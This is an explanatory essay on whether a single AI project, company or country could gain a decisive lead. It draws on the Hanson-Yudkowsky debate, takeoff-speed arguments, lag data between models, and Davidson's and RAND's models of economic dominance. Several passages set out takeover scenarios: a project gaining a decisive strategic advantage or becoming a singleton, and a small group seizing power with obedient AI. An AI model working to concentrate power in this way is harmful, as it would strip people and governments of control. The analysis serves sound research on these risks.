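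The team was also tiny compared with the rest of the computer industry. If a team makes only 1% of the technical progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5%. The other 99% comes from outside and is available to rivals too. Yudkowsky concluded that a team in this position may as well sell its tools, because it has no realistic hope of outcompeting the rest of the world.

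Both men would therefore have predicted Engelbart's failure, so it does little to show which of them is right. They disagree about a tool that does the thinking itself. Such a tool could also take over jobs that the team used to leave to outsiders, and the share of progress a team produces itself makes a big difference. A team that produces 1% of its own progress has to become about a hundred times as productive to double its rate of progress, while one that produces 30% has to become only 4.3 times as productive.

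Yudkowsky also doubted that investors always move quickly to close a gap. Warren Buffett earned unusually high returns for decades, and investors could have kept giving him money, up to hundreds of billions of dollars, until those returns fell to the average. Instead, his company, Berkshire Hathaway, grew mostly by reinvesting its own profits.

### A few big insights or many small ones

The two men disagreed most about *lumpiness*, the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps. Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, or overall design, from its content, or detailed knowledge and skills. He thought content mattered more and that many groups would have to build it up bit by bit.

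Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduced fifteen of Hanson's arguments against the idea that one team would find a powerful architecture and keep it secret. Hanson argued that in sixty years of AI research, overall design had made only a modest difference to performance, new designs had become rarer, and better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware. He also argued that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may not have needed a very different brain. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader's complaint that the works Hanson cited supported his claims much less than his confident wording suggested.

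A year later, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed to a program that seemed to fit his own view better. AlphaGo Zero, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, without using human knowledge of the game. It had a simpler design than its predecessors and became superhuman after three days. Yudkowsky argued that if Hanson were right, DeepMind should have needed many specialised components from many other companies. He accepted that Go is unusually easy to practise, because a program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. But people had the same closed game to study, and they took centuries to develop their knowledge of it.

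Hanson replied that one large advance shouldn't much change estimates of how lumpy AI research is, just as one large earthquake shouldn't change estimates of how common earthquakes are. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He also suggested looking at citations, which are about equally concentrated on the top papers in most fields of science. He would expect citations in AI to be more concentrated if AI research were unusually lumpy.

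In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said much the same of GPT-2 and GPT-3, noting that a simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power had beaten more specialised programs. The two models look like the further lumps Hanson had asked for. But the design was off the shelf because researchers at Google had published it in 2017, and OpenAI built the GPT models on it. A very large insight can therefore spread widely.

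AlphaGo Zero's advantage didn't last long either. In May 2018, seven months after DeepMind published its methods, Facebook released a program based on them that had won all 14 of its games against four top professionals. A big insight produces a long lead only if its owner keeps it secret or has something else that rivals lack. Yudkowsky mentioned that Google had special chips that weren't generally available and that DeepMind had unusual expertise.

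Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* distinguishes the lumpiness of innovations from the lumpiness of tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler had written about the second, which is whether one AI does a thousand jobs or a thousand AIs do one job each. A company could sell a single system that does everything and still have developed it through many small improvements, in which case its rivals would probably be close behind.

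*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. It covered incidental predictions about what would happen before superintelligence, so his small advantage is only weak evidence about whether one project could pull far ahead near the end.

### If knowledge stayed at home

Yudkowsky argued that the leading country isn't far ahead of the others because knowledge crosses borders. If it didn't, a small lead could widen. Suppose two countries learn only from their own discoveries, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its stock of knowledge. If the follower starts with a stock of 100 and grows at 2% a year, a leader that starts with 110 grows at 2.2%.

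| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's stock relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 100 | 1.1 times |
| 20 | 196 | 167 | 1.2 times |
| 40 | 917 | 500 | 1.8 times |
| 45 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 11 times |

The follower is always about four and a half years behind, but the leader's percentage lead widens as growth speeds up, because more progress happens in that time. If both countries instead grew at a steady 2%, the leader would stay 10% ahead.

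Societies that had little contact sometimes ended up with very different levels of technology. When Spanish ships reached the Americas in 1492, no society there was smelting iron, although people in Europe and Asia had done so for more than two thousand years. Isolation was surely not the only reason, but it meant nobody in the Americas could copy the technique.

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky asked whether AI projects would be more like trading countries or more like humans and chimpanzees. If their systems were similar, developers could trade improvements, and might earn more by selling an idea than by keeping it. Yudkowsky compared this to Stephen King selling each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers. If the systems were too different to exchange skills, learning a skill from scratch could be easier than adapting a rival's version.

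Hanson expected AI designs to become more alike. Large language models have mostly followed that pattern, since nearly all the well-known ones use some version of the design Google published.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every T months and the nearest rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and about 400 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks.

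| Lead time | Doubling every year | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.4 |
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | about 400 |
| 1 year | 2 | 8 | about 70 million |

Two-week doublings would run into some physical limit long before a year was over, so the bottom right-hand figure is not a realistic prediction. Capability here also has to be countable, such as the number of equally skilled AI workers a project can run. A project with 400 times as many workers isn't necessarily 400 times as powerful, since they may all be waiting for the same few laboratories.

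The formula helps to explain why intuitions about short leads differ so much in Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson estimated that a single weak AI would have to grow by twenty orders of magnitude to overpower the world. Doing that in a week would mean doubling every two and a half hours, and a project one day ahead would then be about 700 times as capable as its rival. Hanson thought most experts would reject growth anywhere near this fast, and Yudkowsky agreed that it didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI could build molecular machines.

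In Yudkowsky's own example of a one-day lead, a team gets working emulations of researchers a day before anyone else. If the emulations think 10,000 times as fast as people, that day gives them 27 years of thinking time. He didn't expect this to happen, partly because he thought another kind of AI would come first. He used the example to show that races become less stable when a project no longer has to wait for outside suppliers or human researchers.

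### Short takeoffs and gradual ones

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes about twelve weeks before the rival starts. If it lasts twenty years, the leader has completed only an eightieth of it when the rival starts.

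Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. According to a chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), he believed that a lead of months could give a project a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world. The project might then stop its rivals and become a "singleton", a single power that nobody could challenge.

A moderate takeoff may or may not give rivals time to catch up. A three-month lead is half the length of a six-month takeoff but only a twelfth of a three-year one. In the longer one, rivals would have some time to react, and the leader's suppliers and customers would have time to decide whom to support.

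Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI takeoff would be gradual, because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore have a slightly less powerful AI before anyone had an incredibly powerful one. The earlier AI would already transform the economy and give its owner almost as much military strength as the later one would. The incredibly powerful AI would then arrive in a world with many others nearly as powerful.

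Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, so he didn't mean slow by ordinary standards. A one-year lead amounts to 19% more output when output doubles in four years, and twice as much output when it doubles in one.

In 2008, Yudkowsky described something similar for machines that copy themselves. He wrote that no country would suddenly become the only one with such machines, because self-replication comes in degrees. One country's machines might make 90% of their own parts while another's make 99%.

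But a small difference in design can have large effects near such a threshold. Suppose each machine takes 100 parts, and the supply of outside parts is the only limit on production. A country whose machines can make 90% of the parts needs ten from outside for each new machine, while a country at 99% needs one and can build ten times as many machines from the same supply. Christiano's argument is strongest where slightly worse designs produce only slightly worse results, and weaker for a technology that suddenly no longer needs a scarce input.

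### Does copying speed up too?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project could gain the ability to take over the world.

His argument starts with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough for such a conquest. The formula for lead time gives the same result. A thirty-year lead is worth a factor of 4 if capability doubles every fifteen years, and so is a three-year lead if capability doubles every eighteen months.

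During the Industrial Revolution, ideas leaked to other countries before any one country could get thirty years ahead. Kokotajlo expected a single company to leak much less than an economy. He also thought leaks and spying would speed up far less than research, because leaks and spying would still depend on people and institutions working at their present pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

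A project that keeps its ideas to itself gives up revenue. But Kokotajlo didn't think investors would demand profits ten times sooner just because research was ten times faster. He estimated that DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing their work. The best of them is a year ahead, but leaks cut its lead to six months. He wrote that those six months would be like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own assumptions imply 5 to 50 years. The low end of that range is far below the thirty years he thought necessary.

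Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, when every project relies on its own discoveries, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it's as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks as the wind gets stronger.

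Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead is one year. Progress then becomes ten times faster. The leader now gains 900 public ideas and 100 of its own each year, while the rival gains the same 900 and 90 of its own. After a year the lead has grown to 110 ideas, but the rival can gain that many in about six weeks.

In this example, lead time and doubling time both shrink about tenfold, so 2^(L/T) hardly changes. Faster progress makes a leader dangerous only if the lead shrinks more slowly than the doubling time. Kokotajlo thought this could still happen if one company did about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

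Kokotajlo also assumed that the leader wouldn't need to fight a government, because it could gain influence over one through lobbying and other political work. In that case, its lead over other AI companies matters less than whether officials can tell what it is doing.

### Lags between AI models

A few well-known cases show roughly how long rivals have taken to match a new AI system. In each, the developers of the rival system also published its *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers could run it.

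| System | Announced | Roughly equal open system | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Facebook's ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 7 months |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Copy by two young computer scientists, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

Four cases are too few to show a trend, and systems described as "roughly equal" still differ in many ways. For example, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics and programming but not in everything. The dates also reflect more than how quickly rivals copy, because rivals may already have been working on the same idea.

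OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two outsiders used OpenAI's description of the model to build their own with about $50,000 worth of computing, three months before OpenAI released the original. With o1, OpenAI published much less and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. But its announcement showed that letting a model reason for longer gave much better answers, so rivals knew which approach to pursue.

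Rivals can also use *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used 52,000 examples produced by an OpenAI model to turn a small Meta model into a passable assistant for less than $600. Such cheap copies tend to pick up the original's style more easily than its knowledge. Distillation can work much better with more and better examples. DeepSeek used about 800,000, most of them written by its R1 model, to teach smaller models to reason. The leader can slow rivals down by limiting access or hiding its model's reasoning, but customers still have to see the answers.

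How often first place changes hands is another rough measure of how quickly rivals catch up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, GPT-4 held first place for most of a year. Then, between late March and early August 2024, the lead went from OpenAI to Anthropic, back to OpenAI and on to Google. Such changes suggest that the companies are closely matched, but they also reflect release dates. If three equally good companies each release a better model every six months, with the releases evenly spaced, first place changes hands every two months.

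Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies have not released. If Anthropic finished training a model in July 2026 and still had not released it in November, such a comparison would understate the company's position by at least four months. It would overstate Anthropic's lead if a rival had a better unreleased model.

### Lags in a faster race

Any of these lags could change if AI sped up research. Copying involves some work that AI can do, such as writing code and analysing experiments, and some waiting for people or equipment. Suppose capability doubles every year and the rival is six months behind, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4. AI then makes progress ten times faster, so capability doubles about every five weeks.

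| How the rival's copying changes | Lag | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None of it gets faster | 6 months | 32 times |
| Five of the six months' work gets ten times faster | 6 to 7 weeks | 2.4 times |
| All of it gets ten times faster | 18 days | 1.4 times |

Kokotajlo's original argument is close to the top row. That row seems too pessimistic for a rival with good AI, which could use it to study the leader's products and repeat its experiments. The bottom row seems too optimistic, because the rival's AI would be somewhat worse than the leader's and some of the delay would come from getting permission, negotiating contracts, waiting for chips and the like. A rival that first has to build a data centre could be more than a year behind before it starts.

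The rival also has to see something worth copying. If capability doubles every five weeks and the leader releases only models that are six months old, its customers and competitors see models about 32 times less capable than those its own staff use.

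## Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest

A project six months ahead of its rivals may have much better AI and still account for a tiny part of world output. To produce most of the world's output, the project or its country would have to outgrow everyone else. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson asked whether the country leading in artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do this without attacking anyone, once machines did physical as well as mental work.

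### When larger economies grow faster

If every country grows by 3% a year, nobody's share of world output changes. Davidson thought AI and robots could end this stability, because a country could use its output to build more workers, who would then produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He represented this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current output. With k at 0.001, an economy producing 30 starts out growing at 3% a year, and one producing 20 at 2%.

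| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 63% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 69% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 98% |

A few months later the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, but Davidson's argument doesn't depend on that. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both speed up along the same path until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival.

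Large countries don't generally grow faster than small ones today, because machines and ideas cross borders. The formula would apply to a single country only if that country were largely isolated from others.

### Why the leader needs half of world output

When countries trade, the relevant economy is the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose it stopped trading while all other countries continued to trade with each other, and both sides had the same technology. With world output at 100 and k still at 0.001, the rest of the world would grow from 75 to 300 in ten years and the United States from 25 to 33. The US share of world output would fall from 25% to 10%.

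A country with 60% of world output would outgrow the rest after such a split, but it would give up much of the output it could have had by staying. If the world stayed together, total output would reach 500 after eight years and the leader's 60% would be 300, compared with only 115 on its own. After 16 years alone, the leader would have 1,500 against 111 for everyone else, or 93% of the total. Davidson noted that the leader might end up richer in the long run if output eventually stops growing, since it would then hold most of the world's output. It might also end up poorer if continued trade would have let the world reach a higher level.

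The United States would go from a quarter of world output to more than half if it matched Britain's past growth relative to the rest of the world. Davidson pointed out that Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces $1 for every $3 produced elsewhere. An eightfold relative gain would make that $8 for every $3, or a little over 70% of the total. The same gain would take China from about 20% to two thirds.

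Britain made its relative gain over 400 years, so it needed to grow only about half a percentage point a year faster than everyone else. To make the same gain in 20 years while other countries grow at 3%, the United States would have to grow at about 14% a year. Britain also started small, so the rest of the world was a huge market for its goods. A country that already produces a quarter of the world's output has less room to grow by selling to others.

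The United States and its allies might not need such a rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. But at 3% growth, that would put them only about eight months ahead of a rival bloc made up of the rest of the world. For that lead to amount to seven doublings, output would have to double every five weeks. Davidson thought doubling times of weeks might be possible near the limits of technology, but the allies would have to stay united until then.

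### What separation would cost

No country can make everything it needs. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. An isolated United States would have to repeat decades of ASML's work before it could produce such chips.

Davidson imagined a sudden split that cuts everybody's output to a third. A leader with 60% of the total would still have 60%, and the loss would matter less the faster it grew. To recover, its output would have to triple, which takes 37 years at 3% growth, 19 months if output doubles every year, and about seven weeks if it doubles every month. If recovery were that quick, a government might accept the loss in return for lasting dominance.

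The equal loss is a convenient assumption. Suppose the leader's output falls from 60 to 20 because it can't make chips, while the rest of the world's falls only from 40 to 30. The leader's share of the total then drops from 60% to 40%, and the others can outgrow it. A country thinking of leaving would need to know in advance which imports it couldn't replace, which is hard to work out for an economy with millions of products.

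Davidson considered a gradual separation more likely. The leader would keep trading while it built its own versions of what it imports, so its output would never fall. It also might not have to stop trading at all. If other countries believed it could separate and still outgrow them, they might accept a trade deal that left it on course to do so. But they would also learn from whatever they bought from it.

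### How much effort it takes to stop copying

Davidson found the most convincing objection to his argument to be that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods that other countries had already developed. After AGI, foreign buyers could take apart the leader's robots and chips, and use distillation to improve their own models.

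The leading country's own firms would help other countries keep up. Suppose an American company sells a robot to a Brazilian factory, and each side gains $1 million. Brazilian engineers also learn things from the robot that are worth $5 million to other firms outside the United States. The sale makes America richer but reduces its share of world output. The company has no reason to turn the sale down, so to prevent that loss of share, the government would have to ban such sales or somehow charge other countries for the knowledge.

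A government that did this would choose a larger share over a larger income. It would also have to shut out friendly democracies, which many Americans would oppose. Davidson saw two ways it could happen anyway. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy. Or the United States and its allies might deny AGI to authoritarian countries by extending their existing export controls on chips. He thought the alliance was more likely, and that China could lead a similar bloc.

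He tentatively concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He didn't know whether any country would make that effort.

An alliance could also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and 14 of the 26 can do it again. Anyone who joins the first breakaway might be on the losing side of the next. Davidson thought a shared ideology, or AI that made promises enforceable, could hold an alliance together. This risk is smaller for a single country, since its government can stop a region from leaving, but no single country currently comes close to the alliance's half of world output.

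### Who profits when AI is for sale abroad

Davidson expected a lot of technology to spread by default. AI can do the thinking, but it still needs factories, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore earn much more by selling abroad. In his example, American AI shows workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany.

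Who profits depends on how many companies sell AI. Suppose AI raises a factory's output by $10 billion a year and costs $1 billion to run.

| Sellers of AI | Factory pays | Sellers' profit | Factory's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Just under $10bn | Almost $9bn | Almost nothing |
| Several, competing on price | Just over $1bn | Almost nothing | Almost $9bn |

The factory is in Germany in both cases, but the national accounts differ greatly. A payment for American AI is a German import and counts as American output. With only one seller, the United States could account for most of the world's measured output while most of the world's factories were elsewhere. It could easily lose this lead without any machines moving. As soon as a Chinese company offered AI that was nearly as good, the price would fall and most of the $9 billion would become German output.

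Real cases would fall between the two rows. A few very capable AI systems might learn to keep prices high without any formal agreement. Some factories also have no close rivals. A lone AI seller would have to bargain with ASML, for example, which could wait for a second AI company to catch up. An American company could also buy the German factory. The profits would then be American, but Germany could tax them.

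Kokotajlo doubted that the location of factories would matter much. European colonisers built mines, plantations and railways on other continents, and much of the profit went to Europe. But the colonisers also had soldiers and governors there. The comparison with colonialism works better for a country that can enforce its claims abroad than for a company that relies on local courts, such as those in Germany.

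He also thought that German engineers, working at human speed, would finish copying a product only after it was obsolete. Davidson replied that the Germans would also have AI, bought from American or Chinese companies. Once the leader's software stopped improving so quickly, other countries would get AI about as good as the leader's, and they could still catch up if building robots and factories took many more years. Kokotajlo thought the leader would already own most of the useful equipment by then. He believed that even a country as small as Israel might manage this with a six-month lead, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it.

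### A lead with a tipping point

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, modelled the contest between a leader and a follower without assuming that larger economies grow faster. The model tracks the gap in the quality of their AI and the gap in how widely they use it. Both gaps tend to close, as the follower copies the leader's AI and the leader runs out of new places to use it. But wide use also gives developers data and experience that improve AI, and firms use better AI more widely. If there are enough computers, the lead keeps growing when

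β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β is how much wider use improves quality, and ρ is how much better quality increases use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. (Sytsma gives them negative signs, which cancel out in the product.) If those rates are 15% and 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.03. With β and ρ both at 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. With both at 0.2, it is 0.04, and even a tiny lead can keep widening without any AI that improves itself.

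A shortage of computers slows the leader, but it can protect the lead if the leader spends its extra income on more of them. In one case of Sytsma's model, β is 0.5, the gap in AI quality closes by 15% a year and the gap in computers by 20%. The follower then catches up if the leader's extra spending on computers is about 2% of its output, but falls further behind if it is 5%. Slow capital markets delay this but don't prevent it.

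Nobody has measured β or ρ for advanced AI, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The results depend heavily on that range. If the gaps close at the fastest rates he allowed, 30% and 36% a year, and computers are plentiful, the lead still widens in about 65% of draws. If β and ρ could only go up to 0.3, it would never widen at those rates. The simulations are therefore good evidence that a runaway lead is possible, but not of how likely it is. The model also has only one product, so neither side can withhold something the other needs, as the Netherlands could with ASML's machines.

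Sytsma finds that a follower gets much better results by acting while the gap is small. The follower may be able to delay or avoid falling permanently behind if ordinary use of AI is driving the gap, but late action achieves much less if the cause is self-improving AI.

### A second Great Divergence?

Historians use the term *Great Divergence* for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Other countries could eventually copy the machines, but a delay can leave a lasting gap even without secrecy. Suppose two countries are equally rich and growing at 2% a year. One adopts a technology that raises its growth to 10%, and the other adopts it ten years later. The first country is then 2.1 times as rich as the second. It stays that far ahead unless the second grows faster than 10% for a while, which would be catch-up growth of the kind Japan had after 1945.

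Low wages can slow the spread of a new technology. A robot that replaces one worker and costs $40,000 a year saves money for a Swiss employer who pays that worker $80,000, but not for an Ethiopian employer who pays $2,000. Gains from AI could therefore spread quickly among rich countries and slowly to poor ones, even without export controls.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asked whether AI would repeat the pattern. Over the past 25 years many developing countries have grown faster than rich ones, and the EU's share of world output has fallen from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. On most measures of AI, the Council ranks the United States first, China second and the EU third. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures probably overstate how far China is behind, since they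 leave out Chinese public spending on AI, which an estimate cited by the Council puts at $56 billion in 2025. The Council advises the US president, and its paper promotes his AI policies.

Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) described the main purpose of the Council's paper as documenting a growing divide between wealthy countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind. One study the Council cites found that this divide depends partly on which workers AI replaces. Poor countries would lose more ground if AI replaced unskilled workers, which is plausible because cheap labour is often their main advantage.

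The estimates that the Council of Economic Advisers collected imply much smaller shifts than Davidson had in mind. They range from about 1% to 45% extra output, mostly over ten years. If AI raised American output by 7% and no other country gained, America's share of world output would rise from 25% to 26.3%. With a 45% gain, the highest estimate, it would reach 33%, still well below half.

The Council deliberately left out AI that could do all human work, and cited Hanson's growth rate of 45% a year for that case. If the United States alone grew that fast while everyone else grew at 3%, it would pass half of world output in a little over three years. But in Hanson's model everybody can buy the machine workers. For one country to pull very far ahead, AI would have to be far more capable than the Council assumed and much harder for other countries to get than Hanson assumed.

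### One company against the world

In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson called it "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow everyone else, though he thought this less likely than a country doing so. A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help others catch up.

The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might automate its research before anyone else, use its better results to attract money, and buy most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental work, after adjusting for quality. But it would still need factories, mines and power stations. Davidson valued the world's productive equipment and buildings at about $400 trillion. Even $1 trillion would buy only a quarter of 1% of them, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines.

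| Time for the company's equipment to double | Time to grow from $1tn to $400tn |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 2 years 2 months |
| 1 year | 8 years 8 months |

These times would be longer if the rest of the world's equipment also grew. Davidson supposed that the company had nine months before a rival matched its AI, so its equipment would have to double every month. He expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, so he bet against the company. He later decided that the relevant AI was the much better kind available after a burst of software progress, which would improve the company's chances. The company could also get faster with practice. If each doubling took a fifth less time than the one before, the first could take two months.

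Kokotajlo suggested that a company might pay for this by selling software, films, new medicines and its second-best AI, while keeping its best technology for itself. It would use the money to buy raw materials and hire people to build its first robot factories. Once those factories could supply each other, the company would no longer need customers, and the money it had earned would hardly matter.

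Until then, the company would depend on trade, which also makes its partners richer. Suppose the company produces $1 trillion a year, everyone else produces $100 trillion, and output grows only through deals that benefit both sides equally. Once each side has gained $100 trillion, the company produces $101 trillion and the others produce $200 trillion. However much they trade, the company never reaches half of total output. If it kept 80% of the gains, it would reach half once the combined gain was $165 trillion. As a monopolist, it might keep 80% when selling to customers who have no alternative, but it would probably keep less when buying from suppliers like ASML, whose knowledge it would need months or years to reproduce.

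Investors would also get a share of the gains. To spend $1 trillion quickly, the company would probably have to sell shares or borrow. If it sold a fifth of its shares, a fifth of its later profits would belong to outsiders. The company could produce most of the world's output while millions of savers owned part of it. Those savers might have as much trouble collecting as the lenders in Shulman's scenario, though. Rivals could raise money too, as Miller argued, but they would still need comparable AI.

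Governments have the most obvious means of stopping the company. It would need land, electricity, permits and ports, and its robot factories could also make weapons. The American government could tax the company, break it up or take it over, and other governments could seize any plants on their territory. Davidson expected the company to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases in court, and try to make the government dependent on its services. Kokotajlo thought it might even persuade officials to combine the country's AI computers into one national project led by the company, in which case it would outgrow the world as part of a state.

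### Sunlight and other unclaimed resources

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argued that a country able to collect the rest could raise its output enormously, if it had enough raw materials to build with.

A country could make a temporary economic lead permanent by taking resources in space. Suppose the United States produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. When technology reaches its limits, other countries will catch up, and America's share will fall back towards its share of the world's land, people and equipment. But if the United States has taken 90% of the solar system's energy by then, it can keep roughly 90% of output after everyone has the same technology.

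It is less clear that a country could take more than its existing share. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries could see what was at stake. The first country to arrive might get more than its share by occupying the best sites. A billionfold expansion takes about 30 doublings, so other countries would have 30 years to join in if output doubled every year, but only two and a half years if it doubled every month.

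The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. The treaty doesn't clearly settle who owns the minerals or energy that a company collects there, and American law has allowed companies to keep what they extract since 2015. A country far ahead of the others might also ignore the treaty. Davidson left military responses out of his argument, but rivals might well use force if they expected one country to take nearly everything. Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons still limit what the United States can make it do. Unless the leader found a reliable defence against such weapons, it could outgrow the rest of the world without being able to control it.
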